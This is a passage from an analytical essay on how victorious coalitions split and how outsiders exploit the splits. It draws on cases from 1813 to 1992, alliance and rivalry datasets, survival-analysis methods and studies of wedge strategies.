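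Bulgaria made peace with its neighbours at Bucharest on 10 August. If the window opened with the attack on 29 June, it lasted 42 days. The Ottomans took 13 of those days to respond. They already had an army in the fortifications outside Constantinople, just as Frederick had one ready in 1740.

### Talleyrand at Vienna

Napoleon abdicated on 6 April 1814. Tsar Alexander I of Russia, whose army was occupying Poland, wanted to keep nearly all of it. Prussia would lose Polish land under this plan and wanted the kingdom of Saxony in return. Austria didn't want the Russians so far west or the Prussians along another stretch of its border, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, feared these changes would upset the balance of power.

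The four allies had meant to settle such questions among themselves before consulting France. Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, reached the peace congress in Vienna on 23 September. He defended the rights of legitimate rulers, including the king of Saxony, and asked for no territory, so Austria and Britain could accept French help without returning anything they had just taken from France.

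At the end of December 1814 the Prussian chancellor, Hardenberg, hinted at war if the others refused him Saxony. On 3 January 1815, 272 days after Napoleon's abdication, Castlereagh for Britain, Talleyrand for France and Metternich for Austria signed a secret treaty. Each country promised 150,000 men if one of them was attacked, though Britain could pay for foreign troops instead. Talleyrand told his king the next day that the coalition was dissolved for ever. Within about ten days France had joined the committee in which the great powers made the real decisions.

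Talleyrand used the split to win France an alliance and a place in the negotiations, but it closed about five weeks after the treaty was signed and less than five months after he arrived in Vienna. By the second week of February, Russia had given up some of its Polish claims and Prussia had settled for a part of Saxony with about two-fifths of its population.

The treaty of January 1815 was also a milder break than Bulgaria's attack. It was defensive and secret, and the allies did not fight each other. Under a stricter rule that requires fighting, this coalition never broke.

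### How quickly the allies of 1814 reunited

Napoleon escaped from Elba and landed in France on 1 March 1815. The news reached Vienna on 7 March, and the powers declared him an outlaw on 13 March. The coalition had taken nine months to break, but it re-formed on 25 March, eighteen days after the news arrived, when Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia renewed the treaty of Chaumont and again pledged 150,000 men each.

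Napoleon tried to reopen the split. When he reached Paris, he found a copy of the secret treaty that the king's fleeing ministers had left behind, and he sent it to Tsar Alexander. It was strong evidence that Britain and Austria had been preparing to fight Russia. According to a well-known story, the tsar showed the treaty to Metternich and threw it in the fire. Alexander stayed in the alliance because Napoleon was a greater danger than disloyal allies.

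The allies had unusual advantages in 1815. Most of their rulers and ministers were in the same city when news of Napoleon's return came, they had not yet sent all their soldiers home, and they could copy an agreement they had signed a year earlier. They had also just settled their dispute over Saxony. If Napoleon had landed in the first week of January, before that settlement, they might have taken longer to reunite, though probably not much longer.

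The four powers made a new alliance in November 1815, after Waterloo, and brought France into it in 1818. Davis notes that Alexander opposed breaking up France partly because he wanted some French threat to remain. He expected that threat to stop Austria and Prussia from following policies of their own.

### The Allies of 1945 and the choice of marker

No battle or treaty marks the end of the alliance that defeated Germany. In early April 1945, five weeks before the German surrender, Stalin accused the Americans and British of secretly negotiating with German commanders in Italy. Yet the Allies finished the war together, and that summer they met at Potsdam to arrange the occupation of Germany.

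The first good sign after the war that the Allied coalition was splitting came in Iran. British and Soviet troops had occupied the country in 1941 and promised to leave within six months of the war's end, by 2 March 1946. The British left, but the Soviets stayed and protected a separatist government in Iranian Azerbaijan, in the north. The United States protested, and Iran complained to the new United Nations.

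A year later, on 12 March 1947, President Truman asked Congress for $400 million for Greece and Turkey and said that the United States should support free peoples resisting subjugation. This speech, known as the Truman Doctrine, made opposing Soviet expansion a declared policy. A historian who dates the split by a use of force, or something close to it, could choose 24 June 1948, when the Soviets cut off the roads and railways to the western sectors of Berlin.

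| First hostile act | Days after Germany's surrender, 8 May 1945 | Days after Japan's surrender, 2 September 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops overstay in Iran, 2 March 1946 | 298 | 181 |
| Truman Doctrine, 12 March 1947 | 673 | 556 |
| Blockade of Berlin, 24 June 1948 | 1,143 | 1,026 |

The answer therefore ranges from six months to just over three years. The Iranian date is the most useful, because an outsider gained from the split within weeks. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, offered Moscow an oil concession, subject to approval by a parliament that Iranians had yet to elect. Soviet troops left by 9 May 1946. In December the Iranian army retook Azerbaijan, and in October 1947 the new parliament rejected the oil deal. Historians disagree over whether American pressure or Qavam's promise did more to bring about the withdrawal, but Qavam could hardly have bargained so well if the two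 great powers had still been acting together.

Defeated Germany took much longer to benefit from the victors' split than France had. France had kept its government, its army and a very able foreign minister in 1814, while Germany had none of these in 1945. West Germany did not join the Western alliance until ten years after the surrender.

Davis thinks 1945 is the only one of his cases that fits the theory that victors turn on each other, and that it fits badly. The United States did not resist the Soviet Union's territorial gains as such. In the autumn of 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes was willing to let Moscow control Eastern Europe's foreign and defence policies if it allowed free elections and open trade there. Davis thinks the alliance broke down mainly because Stalin refused these terms. Churchill also sided with the United States, the stronger of his two partners, although the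 theory predicts that he would side with the weaker one. Predicting which victors will quarrel therefore requires knowing what they want as well as how strong they are.

### Kabul in April 1992

The Afghan resistance parties fought the Soviet army and then the government it left behind under Mohammad Najibullah. He fell from power on 16 April 1992, after his northern militia commander, Abdul Rashid Dostum, changed sides. On 24 April most of the party leaders, meeting in Pakistan, agreed on an interim government. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, who led one of the best-armed parties, rejected the agreement even though it offered his party the post of prime minister. By 25 April his men were fighting for the capital against those of Dostum and Ahmad Shah Massoud, the other leading commander.

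Nine days had passed since Najibullah's fall. The parties had never formed a joint command, and several had been killing each other's men for years. Kabul was also very hard to share, since whoever held it could claim to be the government.

The outsider that eventually gained most, the Taliban, did not exist when the fighting began. The movement, led by former religious students, appeared in the southern province of Kandahar in 1994 and took the provincial capital early that November, two and a half years into the fighting. It was backed by Pakistan, which had gained little from its earlier support for Hekmatyar. The Taliban captured Kabul on 27 September 1996.

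The Taliban's opponents reunited too late to save Kabul. Hekmatyar joined the government in June 1996, three months before it lost the city. In October, within about two weeks of the city's fall, Massoud, Dostum and the main Shia party formed a new alliance against the Taliban, who by then held most of the country. Massoud and Dostum reunited only after years of losses and the fall of Kabul, whereas the allies of 1815 reunited on hearing that Napoleon had landed.

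### Two different delays

The four cases differ in how soon the victors turned on each other and in how long an outsider then took to gain something.

| Coalition (third party) | Enemy's defeat | First hostile act between partners | Third party's first gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balkan League (Ottomans) | Peace of London, 30 May 1913 | Bulgaria's attack, 30 days later | Adrianople, after another 23 days |
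| Allies of 1814 (France) | Napoleon's abdication, 6 April 1814 | Secret treaty, 272 days later | The same treaty |
| Allies of 1945 (Iran) | Germany's surrender, 8 May 1945 | Soviet troops overstay, 298 days later | Soviet withdrawal, after another 68 days |
| Afghan parties (Taliban) | Najibullah's fall, 16 April 1992 | Fighting in Kabul, 9 days later | Kandahar, after about another 920 days |

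The Afghan coalition broke up fastest, but the Taliban, the outsider that benefited, took the longest to gain from it. France, Iran and the Ottomans already had a government and at least diplomats in place when the victors fell out, while the Taliban first had to form an organisation. How fast a coalition broke up seems to depend more on whether the partners had armies facing each other over the same land, as they did in Macedonia and Kabul.

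### How often victors end up fighting

These four coalitions are famous because they broke, so they can't show how common such breaks are. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, counted 26 coalitions that had won wars since 1815. In 12 of them (46 percent), at least two members later went to war with each other. The count leaves out quarrels that stopped short of war, like the one over Saxony. It also treats wars between former partners the same whether they came a month or decades later, so it doesn't show how soon such wars typically began.

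Phillips and Wolford also built a game-theoretic model of why some coalitions last. A partner that is growing stronger will soon be able to demand a better share than it accepted at the peace, so the others have reason to fight it first. A defeated enemy that is still powerful can prevent this, because partners who fight each other risk losing everything to it. Statistically, shifting power did make war between former partners more likely, but only where the defeated side was not too strong.

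A defeated enemy can therefore be too weak to use a split among the victors, or so strong that the victors may not split. France in late 1814 was probably close to the ideal strength. It had been beaten badly enough that Austria could think about fighting Russia, but it could still promise 150,000 men. The Balkan case shows that the partners' beliefs matter too. The Ottomans were strong enough to retake Adrianople in July 1913, but Savoff had gambled that they and the Romanians would stay out.

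Davis reaches a more reassuring conclusion from the great-power coalitions of 1814 to 1945. He finds that they rarely collapsed soon after victory and usually took years or even decades to decay. His evidence is good for the coalition against Napoleon, but he counts a coalition as broken only if its members began to balance against each other or could not divide the spoils because each feared the other's gain. A third party can benefit from much smaller disagreements. After the First World War, Britain and France disagreed for years about how hard to press Germany for reparations, and Germany benefited considerably even though the two allies never broke with each other. The British granted a moratorium in December 1921, the French and Belgians occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, and Germany got a new payment plan in 1924.

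Davis also sets aside the Danish war of 1864 because, in his view, Austria and Prussia fell out over who should lead Germany, and the conquered duchies were only the pretext. He may be right about the cause, but it hardly mattered for Italy, the outsider. Austria and Prussia were at war less than twenty months after their peace with Denmark, and Italy gained Venetia as a result. Davis left small and medium powers for later research, which excludes the Balkan League, the clearest example of partners fighting over spoils.

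Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) tested how spoils affect alliances in an experiment where players first fought a joint enemy and could then fight each other over the prize. Allies were more likely to fight each other when peaceful sharing would have given them unequal amounts. Expecting such a fight also made them less effective against the enemy. Letting them promise beforehand not to attack each other did not make peace more likely. People playing for money in a laboratory risk far less than governments do, but a stronger commitment also failed between Bulgaria and Serbia. They signed a treaty that set a line on the map and named an arbitrator, and they were at war with each other within sixteen months.

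## Checking the cases against data on alliances and rivalries

Bulgaria and Serbia went from alliance to war in sixteen months, but one case can't show whether that was unusually fast. For comparison, political scientists have listed every alliance or rivalry that meets a fixed definition, famous or not. The length of an alliance shows how long partners usually hold together before they split. A closer, though still loose, guide to how long a split stays exploitable is the length of a rivalry, which is roughly how long two powers stay hostile once they have quarrelled.

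### What the alliance lists count

The Correlates of War project, which collects data on the causes of war, produced the older of the two main alliance lists. *Formal Alliances, 1816-1965* (Small and Singer 1969) sorts alliances into three classes. In a defence pact the members promise to fight for one another, in a neutrality or non-aggression pact they promise to stay out of a war against a partner, and in an entente they promise only to consult or cooperate. The list counts an alliance from the day the governments signed it. The end is harder to date because governments often let an alliance lapse without renouncing it, and Small and Singer admit that they sometimes had to make a "political judgment" about the year. For example, some of Moscow's allies never formally cancelled their treaties with Tito, but Small and Singer end those alliances in 1948 because neither side felt bound by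 them after Yugoslavia's expulsion from the Cominform.

They also leave out alliances that states made during a war, or in the three months before entering one, unless the alliance survived the war. This removes many of the partnerships an outsider would most like to break. Prussia signed its alliance with Italy 69 days before marching against Austria in 1866, so that alliance would count only if it survived the war.

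The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project (ATOP) records what each treaty obliged its members to do. Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007), in *Allying for Peace*, put its total at 648 alliances between 1816 and 2003. According to QoG, a data catalogue at the University of Gothenburg, version 5.1 covers treaties up to 2018. ATOP also uses the date of signature as the start. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, explain that the coders decide when an alliance ended by looking first at what the governments said. For example, Kenya took no active part in Ethiopia's war with Somalia in 1977 and 1978, but Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, so the coders treat it as continuing. If the governments said nothing, the coders end an alliance at its expiry date, at a clear breach of a major promise, at a break in diplomatic relations, or when the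 members sign a new treaty that replaces or contradicts it.

### What the rivalry lists count

*War and Peace in International Rivalry* (Diehl and Goertz, 2000) identifies rivalries by counting militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. It lists 1,166 rivalries since 1816 but classes only 63 as enduring. The usual test for an enduring rivalry is at least six disputes over at least twenty years. Such a rivalry starts with the first dispute and ends once ten years pass without another. *The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl, 2006) extended the list to 2001 and added criteria beyond the number and spacing of disputes.

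William Thompson and his co-authors look instead at what governments thought of each other. In their work, a strategic rivalry starts when two governments begin to see each other as threatening competitors and ends when they stop. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson (2008), in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, found 173 such rivalries in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. According to a chapter of the same book, *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008), strategic rivals opposed each other in 58 of 75 wars. *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*, which summarizes a later list by Thompson and David Dreyer, gives the start and end years of 197 rivalries.

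Thompson's method suits the study of splits better, because an outsider can exploit hostility long before any fighting starts. Someone who counted only armed disputes would miss the Soviet-Chinese quarrel in July 1960, when Moscow withdrew its experts. But the method requires judging from diplomatic history what governments thought, and two careful readers may date the same rivalry differently.

The typical length of a rivalry also depends largely on which list is used, so a figure means little unless the list is named. The median enduring rivalry has to be at least twenty years long, because the definition excludes anything shorter. About 95 percent of the 1,166 rivalries did not qualify as enduring, so the median for the whole list must either be far lower or describe a much milder conflict.

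### How to measure something that hasn't ended

Some alliances and rivalries are still going when a researcher stops collecting data. These cases are called censored, because the researcher knows only their minimum length. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can handle them. Political scientists often call this method event history analysis. *Event History Modeling*, by Box-Steffensmeier and Jones, introduces it to social scientists as a way to relate possible causes to how long a period lasted and whether the event that would end it occurred.

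The method uses two quantities. The survival function, S(t), is the share of cases that last longer than time t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance that a case which has lasted until t ends in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval. A hazard can rise or fall with age, as the human risk of death does when it drops from its high level just after birth and rises again in old age.

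The statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier devised the standard way to estimate S(t) from incomplete data. In an invented example of five alliances, three ended after 2, 5 and 8 years, and the other two were still in force when the researcher stopped watching them after 3 and 10 years. Each time an alliance ends, the researcher multiplies the surviving share by the fraction of alliances still under observation that lasted past that point.

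| Time | Under observation just before | What happens | Surviving share, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | One alliance ends | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 3 years | 4 | Observation of one stops | 0.80 |
| 5 years | 3 | One alliance ends | 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53 |
| 8 years | 2 | One alliance ends | 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27 |
| 10 years | 1 | Observation of one stops | 0.27 |

The median is 8 years, the first time at which the surviving share falls to half or less. Dropping the two censored alliances would give a median of 5 years, as would treating them as if they ended when observation stopped. The 8-year estimate assumes that observation stopped for reasons unrelated to how close an alliance was to breaking.

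If the hazard h is the same at every age, the survival function is S(t) = e^(−ht). Setting it equal to one half gives a median of ln 2 / h, or about 0.69 / h. With a hazard of 0.1 a year, half the cases end within 6.9 years. The mean is 1/h, or 10 years, which is longer than the median because a few cases last a very long time.

### How long alliances last

Leeds and Savun studied 304 two-state alliances signed from 1816 to 1989 and followed them to the end of 2001. They left out treaties that promised only non-aggression.

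| How the alliance ended | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| One or more members broke it | 105 | 8.8 years |
| The members renegotiated its main promises | 75 | 14.3 years |
| It reached its scheduled end | 47 | 7.9 years |
| A member lost its independence to an outside power | 33 | 11.2 years |
| Censored | 44 | Not included |

Leeds and Savun report that the alliances that ended lasted 9.3 years on average, though the four averages in their table imply about 10.6. Both figures are too low for alliances in general because they leave out the censored ones. Of those, 27 were still in force after at least twelve years, and in the other 17 the partners had replaced the treaty with another containing the same main promises.

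Their data also allow a rough estimate of how long the median alliance lasted. The statistical analysis covers 289 of the 304 alliances over 3,878 alliance-years, one for each year that an alliance was in force. Dividing the full set's 260 endings by those alliance-years gives a hazard of about 6.7 percent a year and a median of just over ten years. Even if all 15 alliances missing from the analysis were among those that ended, excluding their endings would raise the median only to eleven years.

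The median time to an ending of any kind is ten or eleven years. For endings that the members chose early, by breaking or renegotiating the treaty, the hazard is about 4.6 percent a year and the median is fifteen years. For broken treaties alone, the hazard is about 2.7 percent a year and the median is roughly twenty-six years. These longer medians assume, unrealistically, that nothing else could end an alliance first, but they are more useful to an outsider waiting for a split, because a treaty that two friendly governments let expire on schedule may give the outsider no opening.

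These medians assume a constant hazard, which is probably wrong. Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, applied a hazard model to 207 alliances and found that they became more likely to dissolve the longer they lasted. This counts against the theory he was testing, that partners build up shared institutions and habits that hold them together. It is also surprising because the fragile alliances in a mixed group usually end first, which makes the hazard appear to fall with age. Treaty end dates may explain the result. In Leeds and Savun's sample, 70 percent of treaties specified a term or the conditions for ending the alliance, and a ten-year treaty is much more likely to end in its tenth year than in its third.

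### What breaks an alliance early

Leeds and Savun used a Cox model to find out what makes governments leave an alliance early. The model estimates how much each condition multiplies the hazard, the rate at which surviving alliances end early, without assuming how the baseline rate changes over time. Their coefficient for a change in a member's power is 0.632, which means such a change raises the hazard by 88 percent (e^0.632 = 1.88). If the baseline rate were constant and half of a group of alliances would otherwise end early within fifteen years, half would now do so within about eight.

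Leeds and Savun counted a change in power when either member's share of the world's military and economic capabilities had risen or fallen by more than 10 percent since signing. A change in either member's political institutions raised the hazard by 53 percent, and a large fall in the outside threat to either member raised it by 62 percent. A new alliance with another state raised it by 226 percent, but Leeds and Savun think this figure is probably misleading, because some governments look for a new partner when they already want to leave the old one.

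The result for threat supports the idea that victorious coalitions are fragile, since they lose their common enemy all at once. But it is the least secure of the four results. It was statistically significant only when Leeds and Savun defined a large fall as more than 30 percent, and not at the other thresholds they tried.

Treaties were less likely to end in a breach when the members were democracies (by 55 percent), when one was a major power and the other a minor one (59 percent), or when the agreement also covered matters such as trade (62 percent). Leeds and Savun expected joint military planning in peacetime to help too, but treaties that required the most planning had twice the risk of a breach. Long and colleagues, who measured the time until allies came into military conflict with each other, found that close military ties made peace last longer. Both results may be right, since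 governments can break a treaty without fighting each other. Long and colleagues were surprised to find that allies who set up permanent organisations, even ones meant to settle their disputes, came into military conflict sooner.

A Cox model normally assumes that a condition multiplies the hazard by the same amount throughout an alliance's life. That may be false, because a revolution might shake a two-year-old alliance and hardly affect a thirty-year-old one. Janet Box-Steffensmeier, Dan Reiter and Christopher Zorn addressed this problem in a 2003 article on international relations, and Leeds and Savun followed their advice. In the model of renegotiation, democracy, institutional change and peacetime military planning failed the test for constant effects. Leeds and Savun let those effects vary with time, and their results did not change. The models of broken treaties and of all early endings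 passed the test.

### Whether allies keep their promises in war

Some alliances fail only when a war begins. Estimates of how often allies keep their promises in war range from about a quarter to three-quarters, mostly because researchers define a promise differently. Storm (2023) reviews these estimates in *Measuring alliance reliability*, written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Two early studies measured how often states joined their allies in war and found rates of 27 and 23 percent. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read the treaties and found that many applied only to certain enemies or regions, or did not require members to fight at all. Allies did what their treaties required 74.5 percent of the time between 1816 and 1945. Leeds found about the same rate in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003).

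Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the data to 2003, and the rate fell to 50 percent. Storm reports a rate of 41 percent for defence pacts alone. The newest estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, is higher. After collecting new data and trying several coding rules, they concluded that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances that a war called into effect over two hundred years. They too found that allies were less reliable after 1945, especially in alliances with many members. But the low figure for those alliances comes largely from a few closely related cases, so the postwar rate is weaker evidence about allies in general than it seems.

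All these figures probably understate how loyal allies are. Attackers avoid alliances that look solid, so the alliances tested in war are mostly the doubtful ones. Long's *A Winning Proposition?* traces this argument to the political scientist Alastair Smith. Storm adds that the usual method counts a promise as kept only if the ally enters the war. She questions whether the United States broke its commitment to Taiwan in the Quemoy crisis of 1958, when it took military measures to support Taiwan but didn't join the fighting. An outsider that expected any given alliance to fail a third of the time would be too optimistic.

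An alliance can also last a long time without being reliable. Long describes one study that found that alliances between democracies last substantially longer than others, and another that found that democracies are less likely to come to an ally's aid.

### How rivalries end

*Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (Bennett 1998) studied 63 enduring rivalries using a Weibull model. In this model the hazard, or the rate at which surviving rivalries end, is proportional to t^(p−1), where t is the rivalry's age, so it rises with age if p is greater than 1. Bennett found that it rose strongly, meaning that older rivalries were more likely to end soon. Domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of an ending. His results for political shocks and security concerns changed with how he measured them, and some causes seemed to work differently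 before and after the Second World War.

The rising hazard may partly come from the definition. If a rivalry must last twenty years to be counted, its hazard is zero for the first twenty years and can only rise afterwards. A researcher can avoid this by measuring time from the point when the rivalry first qualifies. Even so, the finding is a useful warning to outsiders who assume that an old quarrel will continue because it has already lasted a long time. The CIA made a similar mistake in 1988, ten months before Deng and Gorbachev ended a quarrel about thirty years old.

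Old rivalries may also be a poor guide to newer ones. Peace data by Diehl, Goertz and Yahve Gallegos, summarized on Our World in Data, show that rivalries declined between 1900 and 2015.

### What the data leave out

An alliance treaty can stay in force long after the allies stop cooperating. The Soviet Union and China signed a thirty-year alliance in February 1950, and it formally lasted until 1980, eleven years after their armies fought on the Ussuri. Because neither government cancelled the treaty early, it would seem to count under ATOP's rules as one that reached its scheduled end. An outsider who relied on the treaty's dates would have missed at least the first two decades of the split.

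States sometimes sign an alliance because they distrust each other. Long and colleagues quote the historian Paul Schroeder, who considered Austria and Italy, in their Triple Alliance with Germany, the clearest case of two enemies becoming allies mainly to avoid fighting each other. Such a treaty is evidence of a division that an outsider might use.

A rivalry can also last longer than a third power's chance to exploit it. Britain and France distrusted each other for much of the nineteenth century, but they fought Russia together from 1854 to 1856, when the tsar could make little use of their rivalry. Two states can also be rivals for decades while every third party is too weak or too far away to benefit.

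Many splits are missing from the data. The Correlates of War list begins in 1816 and ATOP in 1815, after the wars over Silesia and the separate peaces with Napoleon. Both cover only states, which excludes the Afghan resistance parties, rival princes and quarrelling generals. Thompson and Dreyer's list goes back to 1494, but it dates rivalries only by year. The Balkan allies' war of 1913 lasted 42 days, so its length would round to zero in such a list.

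Above all, none of these lists records when a third party noticed a split or first acted on it. They can help to estimate when splits open and how long hostility lasts, but estimates of the recognition delay and the action delay rest entirely on individual histories.

### How to build the missing dataset

A suitable dataset would have one entry for each pair of a split and a possible third party. Researchers could draw splits at random from Thompson and Dreyer's rivalries, ATOP's broken treaties and a list of royal successions, to avoid favouring famous ones. For each split, they would list possible third parties by a fixed rule, such as every neighbour and every great power. Leeds and Savun began with neighbours and global powers when they listed the states that might threaten an alliance member.

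Two coders would date each split's opening, recognition, first use and closing separately, under both a lenient and a strict rule. Where the evidence is unclear, they would record an earliest and a latest date. Whoever dates the opening should not know whether anyone later exploited the split, because hindsight could bias the date.

Entries in which nothing happened would be the most valuable, because lists of famous cases leave them out. If a split closed before an outsider noticed it, the coders should record that no outsider had recognized it by the closing date. Leeds and Savun treat the different ways an alliance can end as competing risks. The same method would work here, with recognition and closing as the two events that can happen first.

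The work would be slow, since a hundred splits with three possible third parties each would require three hundred searches through diplomatic records. Recent cases would also be hard to include because, as Small and Singer noted, few governments open their diplomatic archives until at least twenty years after the events. Coders could usually use press reports to date the start of a split in the 2010s, but in most cases they would have to wait until the 2030s to learn when foreign governments came to believe it was real.

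## Whether using a split drives the rivals back together

None of the lists of alliances and rivalries records what happens to a split after a third party tries to exploit it. An outsider who threatens one rival may remind both that they share an enemy, while a good enough offer to one may keep them apart for years. Political scientists who study wedge strategies (policies to prevent, weaken or break an alignment between adversaries) disagree about whether concessions or pressure work better.

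### Concessions or pressure

In a wedge strategy, a divider tries to move a target away from the divider's main adversary. Timothy Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argued that the strategies likely to have large effects use selective accommodation, meaning targeted concessions like those Warren Hastings made to the East India Company's enemies in India. Pressure tends to backfire, in his view, because a state that feels more threatened needs its partner more. He also expects concessions to work best when the divider asks for little. Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg (2022), in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, explain that a target gives up less by staying neutral than by deserting an ally, and that it is easier to encourage a state to continue what it is already doing than to change its mind.

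Yasuhiro Izumikawa replied in 2013 that pressure has worked in too many historical cases. His theory depends on reward power, the divider's ability to give the target what it most wants. He argues that dividers usually prefer to offer rewards, but turn to pressure when the target's alignment with the main adversary gravely threatens them and they lack the reward power to break it. A target under pressure asks its partner for more money, weapons or protection. The partner may refuse, or agree and come to resent it.

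Crawford mainly explains which method works, while Izumikawa mainly explains which one governments choose. If Izumikawa is right about the choice, success rates are misleading, because governments would use pressure mostly in hard cases, where they had nothing good to offer. Pressure would then have the worse record even if it worked just as well in comparable cases.

In *China's Wedge Strategies*, Yin (2023) criticises both theories for leaving out mixed strategies, since China often rewards and coerces the same target. Yin also objects that Izumikawa gives no standard for measuring reward power. Without one, analysts could infer that a government had little to offer just because it used threats.

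### German pressure over Morocco

In April 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in the Entente Cordiale. Britain accepted French interests in Morocco and France accepted British interests in Egypt, but neither promised to fight for the other. On 31 March 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany landed at Tangier and declared his respect for Moroccan independence. He wanted to show the French that Britain would not help them.

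At first the pressure worked. On 6 June the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, who had negotiated the entente, lost his post, and the prime minister, Maurice Rouvier, offered to settle directly with Germany. Wallsh and colleagues think Germany could have stopped there and had a success. Instead it insisted on an international conference, which alarmed the British and gave France time to win over Russia, Italy and Spain with concessions. By the time the conference opened at Algeciras in January 1906, British and French officers were discussing how to fight Germany together. The conference ended in France's favour.

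Germany tried again in 1911, after French troops occupied the Moroccan capital, Fez. It sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir on 1 July and asked for the French Congo as compensation. On 21 July David Lloyd George, a British minister who had favoured better relations with Germany, warned in a speech that Britain would not let others ignore it where its vital interests were at stake. In November Germany accepted part of the French Congo. A year later Britain and France promised in an exchange of letters to consult each other if either expected an attack.

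These crises fit Crawford's theory, but they do not prove that German pressure alone tightened the entente. Germany was also building a battle fleet that worried Britain, which would have given it a reason to stay close to France anyway. Stronger evidence that pressure backfired comes from 1905, when France was ready to bargain and drew back only after Germany asked for more.

### Offers to Italy and the Soviet Union

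Concessions can fail too, as Britain found when it tried to keep Italy away from Germany. In an agreement of 16 April 1938, Britain promised to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia if Italy began withdrawing its troops from Spain. Italy nevertheless signed a military alliance with Germany, the Pact of Steel, on 22 May 1939. Britain had little to offer, because Italy already held Ethiopia and Mussolini's next aims included Tunisia and Corsica, which belonged to France.

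Italy stayed out of the war for the first nine months mainly because its forces weren't ready. It joined on 10 June 1940, when France was almost beaten. Britain did better with Spain, which had been ruined by its civil war. With American help, Britain offered Spain economic aid if it stayed out of the war, and Wallsh and colleagues think this probably kept German troops from taking Gibraltar. The offer met both of Crawford's conditions, since it only asked Spain to remain out of the war. Hitler also helped keep Spain out by refusing to promise it all the French territory in Africa that its leader, Francisco Franco, demanded.

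Germany made the Soviet Union a much larger offer in August 1939, while Britain and France were in Moscow negotiating an alliance against Germany. In a secret protocol to the pact of 23 August, Hitler let Stalin have eastern Poland and a free hand in Finland, Estonia and Latvia. Britain and France were asking Stalin to risk a war and could offer nothing comparable. Germany invaded Poland nine days after the pact, and the following spring it could attack France without also fighting in the east.

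In June 1940 Britain sent a new ambassador, Stafford Cripps, to win Stalin back, but he failed. The German-Soviet pact lasted until Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Winston Churchill offered the Soviets help by radio that evening, and on 12 July the two governments agreed to assist each other and make no separate peace. This took twenty days, close to the eighteen that the allies needed to reunite in 1815. Stalin and Churchill had far less in common than those allies did, which suggests that a sudden attack can unite even rivals with little in common.

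### American pressure on China and Chinese pressure on America

In 1949 Washington still hoped to draw Mao's China away from Moscow. China's alliance with the Soviet Union in February 1950, and then the Korean War, made American concessions to China almost impossible. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, kept an embargo on trade with China that was stricter than the one on the Soviet Union. That December his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told British and French leaders that the best way to strain the alliance was to keep China under maximum pressure, so that it would make demands on Moscow.

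Izumikawa uses this policy as evidence that pressure can divide allies. In Wallsh and colleagues' summary of his account, the embargo led Beijing to ask for Soviet support when Moscow was struggling to meet needs at home, and the resulting friction contributed to the later split. In a 2012 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, the historians Chen Jian and Gregg Brazinsky suggest instead that the alliance was weak from the start because of its ideologies and its leaders' personalities. They doubt that the alliance is a good case to generalise from.

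The timing only modestly supports Dulles's policy. It began just as the alliance entered its closest years, so American pressure probably tightened the alliance at first. Pressure may later have helped divide China and the Soviet Union by raising the danger of war. China wanted Soviet backing over Taiwan and Soviet help with a nuclear bomb, and Khrushchev came to think both too risky. If so, the policy took at least three years to work. It also left the United States without an embassy in Beijing when there was finally a split to exploit.

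Meanwhile, China was putting pressure on the United States. In July 1954 Mao told his colleagues that they had to prevent a defence treaty between Washington and Taiwan. On 3 September Chinese guns began shelling Quemoy, to show the Americans how dangerous defending Taiwan might be. Eisenhower's government didn't want a war, but it worried more about looking like an unreliable ally, and it signed the treaty on 2 December.

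A clearer success came in Egypt, where the United States used pressure first and then rewards. In the early 1970s it refused to help President Anwar Sadat recover the Sinai Peninsula from Israel as long as he depended on Soviet troops and weapons. It armed Israel in the war of October 1973, then pressed the Israelis to spare a surrounded Egyptian force and, in January 1974, to begin withdrawing. Egypt cancelled its friendship treaty with Moscow in 1976. Soviet arms had failed to win back the Sinai, but Washington could offer it to Sadat because Israel depended on American help.

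A target's partner can also make counter-offers and threats. The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Early Years of the US-Japan Alliance and Soviet Competition* (2018) reports Izumikawa's later work on these "binding strategies", which examines the Soviet attempt to draw Japan away from the United States. In 1956 Moscow offered to return two of the islands it had taken from Japan in 1945. Dulles warned the Japanese that if they gave up their claim to the other islands, the United States might keep Okinawa. Japan restored relations with Moscow that October but never signed a peace treaty.

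The table measures how soon each target drew closer to the partner that the divider wanted it to leave.

| Divider and target | Method | First step | Target draws closer to its partner | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | Pressure | Tangier, 31 March 1905 | Anglo-French military talks, January 1906 | 9½ months |
| Germany and France | Pressure | Agadir, 1 July 1911 | Lloyd George's warning, 21 July 1911 | 20 days |
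| Britain and Italy | Concessions | Agreement on Ethiopia, 16 April 1938 | Pact of Steel, 22 May 1939 | 13 months |
| Germany and the Soviet Union | Concessions | Pact, 23 August 1939 | Agreement with Britain, 12 July 1941 | Nearly 23 months |
| China and the United States | Pressure | Shelling of Quemoy, 3 September 1954 | Treaty with Taiwan, 2 December 1954 | 90 days |
| United States and Egypt | Pressure, then concessions | First Sinai agreement, January 1974 | Did not happen before the Soviet Union collapsed | At least 17 years |

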